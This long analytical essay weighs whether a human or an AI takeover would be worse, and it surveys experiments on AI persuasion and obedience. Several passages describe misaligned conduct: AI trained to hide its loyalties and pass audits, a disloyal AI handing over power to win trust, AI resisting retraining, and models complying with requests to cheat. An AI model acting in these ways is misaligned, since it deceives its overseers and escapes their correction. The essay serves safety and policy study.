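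Davidson's own doubt is about how developers will train future systems. He expects them to run short of internet text and to train AI largely on automated tasks, such as games and programming, where software scores the result. This would reward drives such as making progress every minute and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with those drives that ruled the world might devote much of the world to efficient work that benefits nobody. Davidson still expects developers to include some training in helpfulness and honesty, so he thinks such an AI would waste large parts of the future but also create a lot of value. He suggests developers could make a good outcome more likely by training a programming AI in a simulated company, with simulated colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treats them.

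The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He guessed that Davidson's argument would hold if developers kept training models on text plus a little feedback. But he expected developers to rely much more on rewarding models for results, as they have since done, and he thought this would make alignment much harder.

Davidson also expects an AI able to take over the world to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, for instance when exchanging threats with a rival. He considers this very important, but concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Anyone who took over the world with AI would presumably have excellent advice, so the AI would have this advantage only over a ruler who ignored it.

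### What kind of person or AI would take over

Most people would never try to seize the world, and most AI systems might not either. The ruler would come from the minority that tried, so the comparison should be between those people and those AIs rather than average ones. Davidson thinks this comparison makes AI look worse, because a takeover by an AI would show that its developers had failed to align it.

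An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Give every possible ruler a score for how well their values would use the future. Zero means a future with nothing of value in it, and a negative score means one that is worse than nothing. People vary fairly little, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. AIs have a better average of 60, but their standard deviation is 30 because nobody knows what future systems will value. Suppose that anyone who scores below 30 would seize power given the chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average score of those below a threshold $t$ is

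$$\mu - \sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{t-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the curve below it.

| | Average score | Share who would seize power | Average score of those who would |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 2% | 26 |
| AIs | 60 | 16% | 14 |

Although the average AI is better than the average person, AIs that seize power are on average much worse than people who do. This is because AIs vary so widely in how good they are that many fall far below the threshold at which they would seize power.

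Davidson drew a similar graph but said its threshold was not quite right. Someone with admirable aims might seize power to achieve them, and someone with terrible aims might hold back out of respect for the law. He thinks a takeover depends mostly on whether an agent respects other people's rights and accepts correction, and only partly on its long-term goals. If an AI took over, that would therefore be strong evidence that its training had failed to teach it this respect and acceptance of correction, but only moderate evidence that it had bad values.

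This correction can reverse the result. Suppose the same shares of people and AIs seize power, but they are now the ones with the least respect for limits. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between respect for limits and good values. If the two scores have a joint normal distribution, the average value score of those who seize power becomes

$$\mu - \rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}.$$

When the correlation is 0.8 for people and 0.3 for AIs, the people who seize power average 31 and the AIs that do so average 46. If the correlation for people stays at 0.8, the AIs do worse than the people only when theirs is above about 0.63. The comparison therefore depends mainly on whether training that fails to make an AI respect limits usually also fails to give it decent values.

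An AI that took over might be indifferent to people or kind to them. A model that had learned only to pursue high scores, as Christiano fears, would not have learned to accept limits or to care about people. But Davidson mentions a view, associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that accepting correction is unnatural for a system with goals. If so, developers might make an AI kind and still fail to make it accept correction.

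The example gives people a higher correlation because Davidson expects those who seize power to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, which psychologists define as narcissism, a manipulative attitude to others and psychopathy. Such a ruler might also be sadistic or vengeful, traits that developers would try not to encourage in an AI. The need for followers has filtered out some of these people, though very unreliably, because a leader who needed many supporters usually had to seem decent to them. AI would weaken this filter if it let a plotter do without followers. Davidson does offer one reason for hope. Ruthless people are often cruel because it helps them get ahead, and a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from cruelty.

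Not every reader thought the argument supported its title. One LessWrong commenter read it and thought human takeover would probably be better than AI takeover, with significant uncertainty. In a separate reply, a commenter pointed out that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where developers barely succeed at it with worlds where they barely fail. An AI that developers narrowly failed to align is more likely to have kept some human values than one whose training went completely wrong.

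### Extinction and permanent tyranny

The strongest objections to Davidson's view concern the worst outcomes. One LessWrong commenter calls the argument "fundamentally mistaken" because neural networks trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from the intended ones, so an AI's goals may be alien to people. The commenter also argues that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals might cause extinction whether or not it aimed to.

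Davidson does not believe that AI will care about alien things. He thinks the world divides naturally into broad concepts that people and AI systems both learn, and that developers will largely succeed in getting AI to pursue good ones. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter observed that an AI could have a goal that people easily understand but did not want. For example, a system meant to identify tumours might learn to identify rulers in the photographs instead. The first commenter accepted this criticism and admitted having no strong evidence that more complex systems would have less understandable goals.

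One commenter also disputed the claim that human rulers want other people around, arguing that nobody in history has had enough power to test it. Hitler protected his inner circle while he murdered other groups, but he needed that circle to stay in power. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI, the commenter thinks Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. The reply was that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, such as wanting to be loved or wanting everyone to cower in fear. But AI companions might be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans, and an uncaring dictator might prefer them, though nobody has good evidence about what such a person would want.

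Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, uses economics to arrive at a similar fear. Once AI and robots could supply everything the elite wanted with less energy than human workers need, he writes, the elite "might see no reason for the masses to exist". He concludes that tyranny may not be much better than an AI catastrophe. He presents this scenario as an unlikely extreme, though, and an elite with no use for people wouldn't necessarily have a reason to kill them. A ruler with enormous wealth could easily afford to keep everyone alive. He would need only a little goodwill, which many dictators have probably had and an AI with alien values might lack.

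Survival also matters because survivors can recover. Tyrannies have always ended so far, but extinction can't. How much this favours human takeover depends on how long a tyranny supported by AI would last. If a regime has the same chance $q$ of ending each year, its chance of lasting $n$ years is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

A regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If AI reduced that yearly chance to one in 100,000, the regime would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting that long.

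AI may make regimes last longer. 80,000 Hours warns that surveillance, persuasion and control technologies could help a small group entrench its rule. *How to make the future better*, an essay on priorities besides preventing AI takeover, argues that after AGI, those with the most computing power could outthink everyone else. A human dictator would age and could change his mind, so his subjects would have some hope that they might lack under an AI ruler. But he could ask his AI systems to extend his life, or to enforce his wishes after his death.

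Tyrannies have also ended because other countries defeated or outgrew them. An article summarised in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of the research group Forethought, examines whether a country could prevent this by dominating space. The first country to do so could try to keep rivals out with satellites that destroy their rockets at launch, and then grow using resources nobody else could reach. The article estimates that setting up such a system would cost $150 billion to $390 billion. It gives about a 5 per cent chance that an early lead in space would let the leader completely dominate everyone else, and about an 85 per cent chance that it would produce a large lead from which rivals could still recover. A takeover of one country could therefore be temporary even if AI made a revolution at home impossible.

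Some futures would be worse than extinction, and Davidson thinks they are more likely under a human, who might torture people out of sadism or revenge. Suppose an AI takeover leaves nothing of value 70 per cent of the time, and a future worth 50 the rest of the time, so it averages 15. A human ruler produces a future worth 30, unless he is a sadist, when it is worth −100. If 10 per cent of such rulers are sadists, human takeover averages

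$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times (-100) = 17,$$

which is slightly better than AI takeover. If 15 per cent are sadists, the average falls to 10.5, which is worse. These numbers are invented, but they show why confident rankings are hard to defend. The answer can depend on how common a rare kind of person is among those able to seize the world, and nobody knows that.

### Does obedient AI trade one danger for the other?

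An AI that does what its user wants is less likely to take over by itself, but more useful to a tyrant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung show that this trade-off isn't inevitable. They define alignment as agreement between an AI's goals and those of some group. If the group is only a company's owners, they can use the AI against everyone else, but if it includes everyone whose interests matter morally, there is no one outside the group for the AI to harm.

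In practice, anyone with enough access to a model can change which group it serves. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a tiny amount of additional training can cheaply undo this. People with access to a model's internal workings can also directly strengthen or weaken traits such as honesty. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore think that an AI built to serve everyone could still end up serving a few.

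They also distinguish between an AI whose goals match its users' goals now and one whose goals will keep matching as the users change their minds. The first could become misaligned when circumstances change. The second is safer in that respect but much more useful to a plotter, who could revise a long plan without losing control. A partially aligned AI could pose both dangers if users could control it well enough to do something catastrophic but not well enough to prevent it from taking over later.

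Developers could try to avoid the trade-off by building AI that obeys the law, as the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe has proposed. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, a paper by Davidson that Forethought summarised in October 2026, tests this idea with three scenarios set in a heavily automated American military. In the simplest scenario, a general who commands armoured vehicles and drones through an AI says that foreign spies have compromised the government. He orders the AI to secure the Capitol and the White House, jam congressional communications and disperse protesters. An AI that followed the law would refuse to carry out the coup, but one that always obeyed its user would go ahead.

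The general then produces a memorandum in which the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, declares the deployment lawful. The AI finds the reasoning unsound, but doesn't know that the office's new head is an associate of the general. If the AI defers to the office, a plotter needs to win over only one legal official instead of many soldiers. But following its own judgement means overruling a legitimate authority, and when it misreads the law, all its copies may make the same mistake. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether it had refused on principle or for some hidden purpose.

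In the third scenario, nobody breaks the law. An AI receives a lawful, authenticated order to connect the whole automated military to a single terminal. Thousands of officers currently control separate parts of the force, but afterwards one person could direct all of it. An AI that followed the law would obey, even though whoever held or stole the terminal could then stage a coup. A separate rule against helping to concentrate power would prevent this, but only if the AI could disobey a legal order from people who seemed to mean no harm.

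Even an AI with perfect judgement would protect people only until someone retrained it. Developers generally want AIs to be *corrigible*, or open to correction, because an AI's goals might turn out to be wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a malicious person could use the access needed to correct an AI to give it harmful goals instead. An AI that resisted retraining would be better protected against tyrants, but it would also resist legitimate repairs, and a misaligned AI has its own reasons to resist retraining.

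One compromise is to build an AI that refuses to take part in a coup but never resists being switched off or retrained, and to require several people to approve any retraining. Suppose there are five approvers who decide independently, and each would approve a necessary repair with probability 0.95 and an illegitimate change with probability 0.3.

| Approvals required | Necessary repair goes ahead | Illegitimate change goes ahead |
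|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99.9% | 16% |
| Four of five | 98% | 3% |
| All five | 77% | 0.2% |

Requiring four approvals would prevent most abuse but reduce safety slightly. That trade-off is much milder than a choice between an AI that always obeys and one that nobody can correct. However, the figures depend on the five approvers being independent, and a leader who could appoint all of them would face little resistance. The AI's refusals would depend on human institutions, and an executive coup works by capturing such institutions.

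### From a human coup to an AI takeover

A person who attempts a coup with AI is likely to make an AI takeover easier. He has to trust AI systems to use force, and he can't have many people supervise them, because most people would oppose the coup. If he wants the systems to be secretly loyal, he has to train them to hide their intentions and pass audits, which a misaligned AI would also need to do. He will probably be in a hurry, and he may follow his AI advisers' plans without fully understanding them.

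A misaligned AI could also gain influence by encouraging ambitious people and helping them. Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521 with a small Spanish force and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies. Many of those allies wanted to end Aztec domination but then came under Spanish rule. An AI could similarly offer a general or a chief executive help against his rivals. Rules that stopped people from seizing power illegitimately would also deprive a misaligned AI of useful partners.

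If the coup succeeded and the AI handed over power as promised, the new ruler might take this as proof of its loyalty. How far it should reassure him depends on what a disloyal AI would have done. Suppose he originally thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the AI was loyal, and that a disloyal one would still hand over power with probability $h$. After the handover, the probability that it is loyal is

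$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3h}.$$

If a disloyal AI would almost always have kept power, so that $h$ is 0.1, the probability rises to 96 per cent. But a disloyal AI might prefer to wait, because it might still need human workers and foreign governments might be more willing to deal with a human ruler. If that makes $h$ 0.8, the probability rises only to 74 per cent. By Weber's definition, an AI that could remove such a ruler at any time would already hold power, even if everyone, including the ruler, thought the ruler held it.

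Some people draw an uncomfortable conclusion from the view that human takeover is much the lesser evil. A dictator could end the competition between AI companies, which is one of the main reasons to expect carelessness, so his coup might prevent something worse. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, a human one would destroy 10 per cent of it, and there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover if nobody stages a coup. The expected loss without a coup is then 20 per cent. If a chance $r$ of an AI takeover remains after a coup, the expected loss with one is

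$$100r + 10(1-r)$$

per cent. This is below 20 only if $r$ is less than about 11 per cent, so a coup would have to nearly halve the risk of AI takeover before it did any good, even on these assumptions.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would. A coup in one country doesn't end competition with other countries unless that country already has a large lead. The prospect of personal rule would also make companies and governments race harder beforehand, since the winner could dominate everyone and the losers would have no protection. And a country where somebody could stage such a coup has probably neglected audits and computer security, which also protect against misaligned AI. Still, the calculation shows that people who want to prevent coups should check whether their proposals make an AI takeover more likely.

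### Preventing one danger without encouraging the other

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a measure a "uniform improvement" if it makes one kind of catastrophe less likely without increasing the risk of the other. They think laws and institutions provide many such measures. For example, independent experts could assess a system before its release, and courts could hold developers liable for the harm it causes. Some technical measures also seem to help with both dangers, while others require a trade-off between them.

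| Measure | Likely effect on AI takeover risk | Likely effect on human takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden goals and loyalties | Lower | Lower |
| Security against tampering with models or stealing them | Lower | Lower |
| Clear limits on what AI may do in armies and governments | Lower | Lower |
| Less competitive pressure to release AI quickly | Lower | Lower |
| AI that follows its users' instructions more closely | Lower | Higher |
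| Placing AI development in a single project | Probably lower | Higher |
| Publishing powerful models for anyone to use | Probably higher | Unclear |
| Faster AI development in democracies | Probably higher | Lower abroad, unclear at home |

Audits and security can stop tampering by both humans and AIs. But if the company's chief executive chooses the auditors and can overrule them, the auditors might catch a misaligned AI and miss the chief executive's own interference.

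A single project would end the race between companies, so its managers could delay an unsafe system without falling behind a competitor. But it would also put the most capable AI under one chain of command and remove the competitors who might otherwise check it. This gives people who fear an AI takeover a reason to support such a project and those who fear a human takeover a reason to oppose it. Bringing in outside auditors and giving several countries a veto would reduce the danger of a human takeover, though each veto would also slow the project's response to an emergency.

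Publishing powerful models would make it easier for independent researchers to study them and would prevent a few companies from keeping the best AI to themselves. But it would also let anyone remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't claim to know which effect would be larger.

The conflict is sharpest over how fast democracies should develop AI. *How to make the future better* suggests that they could speed up, while keeping safety measures, so that autocracies don't come to dominate the world. But speeding up leaves less time to find out whether each system is safe, which could make an AI takeover harder to prevent. The paper also suggests communication tools that governments can't easily censor and wide access to very capable AI advisers, neither of which requires democracies to develop AI faster.

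The conflict may be smaller than it looks if the leading democracy can slow down without losing its lead. An October 2026 article from Forethought argues that the United States could slow its AI research because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. The article estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, enough to do research roughly 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could therefore use some of this advantage to work on safety and to protect its models from spies, whose theft could otherwise erase the lead overnight. Even if the two countries' AI were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. That would help against a foreign autocracy, but it would do nothing to prevent a coup at home, because a few American companies would control the computing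 power that most of those workers depend on.

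## Experiments on AI persuasion

Persuasion could help with either kind of takeover, and researchers have measured how good AI is at it in randomised experiments. Typically, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat by text for about ten minutes with an AI that has instructions to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated to politics. The effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings afterwards:

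$$\text{effect} = \bar{A}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{A}_{\text{control}}$$

An average effect of 10 points could mean that every participant moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of them moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. It doesn't mean that the AI won over 10 per cent of voters.

### How far AI moves opinions

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has led three of the main studies. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. On average, the versions tested moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

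AI moved Americans much less when the subject was a presidential candidate. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues assigned 2,306 US citizens to chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at around 2 to 3 points and estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the effects were about three times as large in Canadian and Polish elections. The biggest shift came in a Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, which voters had presumably thought about less than they had about Trump. Scientific American says the experiment involved 500 people.

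In experiments with 10,417 people, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign video advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Their chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words per conversation as the older ones, which may explain some of the improvement.

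It is harder for an AI to out-persuade a skilled person than a short video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. Most of these persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The participants on the receiving end were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

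| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues and researched them for about 8 hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
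| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No human persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people. But the human persuaders were typing to people who didn't know them, whereas a politician has a reputation and often an audience that already trusts him. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that politicians might do better than the people they tested.

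### What makes it persuasive

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It went from making about 37 factual claims per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

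AI's advantage over these experts therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply. Neither the AI nor a leader who uses it needs to be more eloquent or charming than a champion debater.

Experiments published in 2025 suggest that chatbots persuade partly by citing facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In Lin's study, chatbots that could not cite facts had less than half their usual effect in Canada, and their effect fell by 78 per cent in Poland.

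However, telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same instructions and found no overall benefit. With them, the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 17 percentage points to 13. A campaign would have to test its instructions on each new model.

Additional training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power for training adds 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because the company had given them different additional training. The researchers also trained a second model to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive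 as the older GPT-4o. Models that small can often run on a laptop, so a leader couldn't easily stop others from using AI this persuasive.

Tailoring arguments to the listener made surprisingly little difference. It added 0.4 points on average and never more than one, whether the model knew only a participant's initial opinion or also knew details such as age and party. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a message it had written. Neither study gave the AI anything like the knowledge a personal assistant might gather over years of private conversations, so a much larger effect from such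 knowledge remains possible.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

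The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from the falsehoods, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly may simply get more of them wrong. Listeners are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied to them. Checking every claim would not be enough to protect them, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

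### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month after participants talked to it. Chen and colleagues found that 57 per cent of their chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, about the same proportion as for a video.

In the longest follow-up, most of the persuasive effect had faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

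The fading of the persuasive effect matters less to someone trying to win an election than to someone trying to stay in power without one, because a campaign can hold its conversations in the last week before the vote. A ruler who depended on persuasion for years would have to keep renewing it. Experiments with one conversation per issue can't show whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or make people tired of listening.

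### From opinions to actions

Leaders need supporters who will act for them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in total, talking with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

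The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Supplying information about the issue was effective at changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

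This suggests that a political movement could use AI both to soften its opponents and to get its sympathisers to act. Mobilising sympathisers may be more useful to an aspiring autocrat, who can do a lot with an active minority.

AI also raised money in the last of the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave 21 pence more than the control group after talking to AI, and 7 pence more after talking to professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Giving away part of a small bonus and signing a petition are real actions, but they require little money or effort and carry no risk of prison.

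Even so, AI could reduce a campaign's need for human cooperation. A 14-minute conversation with each of ten million people takes about 2.3 million hours, which would require nearly 1,200 canvassers working full-time for a year, any of whom might quit or talk to journalists. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots agreed to argue for the assigned position in every conversation. But the positions were ordinary, so this doesn't show that the same models would campaign for a dictatorship.

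### Finding an audience

Almost all of these people were paid to take part, and those in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. A leader first has to get people to listen. Chen and colleagues tested how hard that is by advertising conversations with a chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company. One advertisement offered people a dollar to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, only 73 wrote at least two messages in a conversation.

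They then estimated what it costs to change one vote:

$$\text{cost per vote} = \frac{\text{cost of reaching one person}}{\text{chance of persuading that person}}$$

An unpaid conversation cost $3.68 to arrange, including advertising. With a 5 per cent chance of persuasion, that comes to about $74 per vote. Other ways of recruiting people reduced the cost per vote to as little as $48. An online video advertisement costs only 5 cents per viewer, but its estimated chance of changing a vote in the real world is 0.05 per cent, so each vote costs $100.

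This comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect is assumed to survive outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would survive but only 1 per cent of the video's, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14 per cent, the video would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. They acknowledge that their assumptions may be too generous to the chatbot. They also estimate that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce only 57,000 votes, which could decide a close election but wouldn't transform a country.

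These obstacles are much lower for whoever controls a chatbot that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to a chatbot each week, sometimes about politics. The chief executive of a chatbot company, or a government that had taken over the company, could therefore reach an audience without having to attract one. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every campaign had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for.

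A misaligned AI that was already in wide use could also persuade a mass audience, but it might not need one if it could influence the people who audit it or decide how much authority it gets. In every experiment, researchers chose the position and told the AI to argue for it. The results therefore show how useful AI would be to a leader with a cause, and how capable an AI with its own cause might be, but they give no reason to think that an AI would have one.

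### When rivals can answer

Each conversation in these experiments had one persuader, whereas voters in a contested election hear from several. Suppose a leader's AI reaches a fraction $r_L$ of voters and moves each of them by $e_L$ points, while a rival's AI reaches $r_R$ and moves them by $e_R$ the other way. If the effects simply add up, average opinion shifts towards the leader by

$$r_L e_L - r_R e_R.$$

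Suppose both AIs reach 20 per cent of voters, and the leader's moves them by 12 points while the rival's moves them by 9. The leader gains only 0.6 points overall from having the better AI, but he would gain 2.4 if he could keep the rival's from reaching anyone. In this invented example, silencing the other side helps him much more than out-arguing it, as seems to have been true for the Nazis once they controlled German radio.

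The sum may overstate how much rival AIs cancel out each other's persuasion, because people might trust whichever AI they spoke to first. Or it may understate this, because one side's AI could point out the other's false claims. Rivals can also attack an AI's credibility. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Just revealing that the persuader is a machine seems to have little effect. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot that said it was an AI was not significantly more or less persuasive than one that claimed to be human.

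A leader's opponents can use a small model that anyone can adapt to answer him, even if he controls the biggest models. It would help them much less in a country where he can block their software or arrest the people who use it.

### Persuading an officer to break the law

None of these experiments tested whether AI could get an officer to obey an unlawful order. An officer who joins a failed coup may lose his freedom or his life, while a survey participant who changes his mind about housing policy loses nothing if he is wrong. The officer also has colleagues to consult and procedures for confirming an order.

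An officer's opinion of the government may not decide whether he joins a coup if, as Singh argues, he mostly wants to end up on the winning side. A private conversation is a poor way to convince him that a coup will succeed, because his colleagues don't know it took place. An AI could tell each officer that the others had already agreed. Participants' failure to notice false claims suggests that some officers might believe it, though they could also phone one another to check.

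In the earlier example of an army with ten units, the effect of persuasion would depend heavily on how loyal the army was to begin with. Suppose a conversation made each unit 13 percentage points more likely to comply. This is roughly the size of the effect on survey ratings, and there is no evidence that it would carry over. As before, a coup needs eight units, and the units decide independently.

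| Chance that each unit complies | Plotter's chance before persuasion | Plotter's chance after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, rising to 83% | 38% | 77% |
| 10%, rising to 23% | About 1 in 2.7 million | About 1 in 4,500 |

Persuasion of this strength could be decisive for a plotter if the army is already wavering, but it would be almost useless if the army is loyal to the constitution.

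## Experiments on obedience and defiance

A plotter who replaces officers with machines no longer has to persuade the officers, but does need the machines to obey. If an AI obeys a power-seeker, there is no longer a chance that a human helper would refuse, but an AI that defies its legitimate operators may itself be dangerous. OpenAI wants safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model. Researchers have mostly tested for these two dangers separately.

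### Dishonest orders

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how readily people and machines cheat on someone else's behalf. They used a standard test of honesty in which a participant privately watches ten rolls of a die, reports the results and earns one US cent per point, so reporting a six every time pays the most. In the main comparison, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human and for an AI to report the rolls for them. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus for following their instructions.

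Almost all the agents, human and machine, reported honestly when told to. When told to cheat as much as possible at a die-roll task, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and people 42 per cent, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. In a second task, which gave participants a reason to under-report their income for tax, GPT-4 complied 61 per cent of the time and people 26 per cent. The difference between GPT-4 and people persisted when the researchers gave each the instructions meant for the other.

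Köbis and colleagues then tested three safeguards: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting them. They put each message either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. All three reduced cheating. The ban worked best when placed at the end of the request, but even then it usually didn't eliminate cheating. The ban is also hard to use widely, because somebody has to foresee each kind of wrongdoing and forbid it by name. A would-be dictator who wrote his own instructions would leave it out.

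People also asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent when they had to tell a machine exactly which number to report for each roll. Only about 15 per cent were honest when they could turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" and let the machine work out the rest. A ruler could tell a security system to keep the capital calm without ever ordering it to shoot anyone. Rules requiring an AI to refuse unlawful orders might not help much in that case, because the order would sound lawful.

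This is the most direct evidence that replacing people with machines can remove a check on wrongdoing, because both received the same instructions. But the cheating was over a few cents, and the models are now old. People were also a weak check, since 42 per cent of them cheated for a stranger who asked them to.

### Requests for power

PowerBench, which Martorell and colleagues published in 2026, is closer to politics. This test contains 576 requests, each about 100 words long, for advice on changes that would shift power in settings such as government, workplaces and the media. In one, a newly qualified researcher wants sole control over the terms of a country's largest open-access archive, which are now decided by a vote of all its contributors. No request mentions a method or anything illegal, so neither can explain a model's response. Another 192 requests would not shift power but might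 still make a cautious assistant refuse, such as requests for dark fiction or an account of how a type of scam works.

The researchers put the requests to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, and collected almost 496,000 responses. Another AI model judged each response, counting it as a refusal only if nothing significant in it would advance the user's goal. A lecture followed by useful advice therefore counted as help. The table gives the average refusal rates for the basic English requests.

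| What the request would do | Refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Somebody else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from somebody else | 23.6% |
| The user takes power from one person | 13.8% |
| The user takes power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| No power shifts, but a cautious assistant might refuse | 20.3% |

Every model refused requests for help taking power more often than requests for help gaining it harmlessly. Their refusals therefore seem to depend on who would lose power and how many people that would affect. The models still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. This isn't necessarily alarming, because people also seek power when they run for office or apply for a powerful job, and an assistant that refused all such requests would be useless for ordinary politics.

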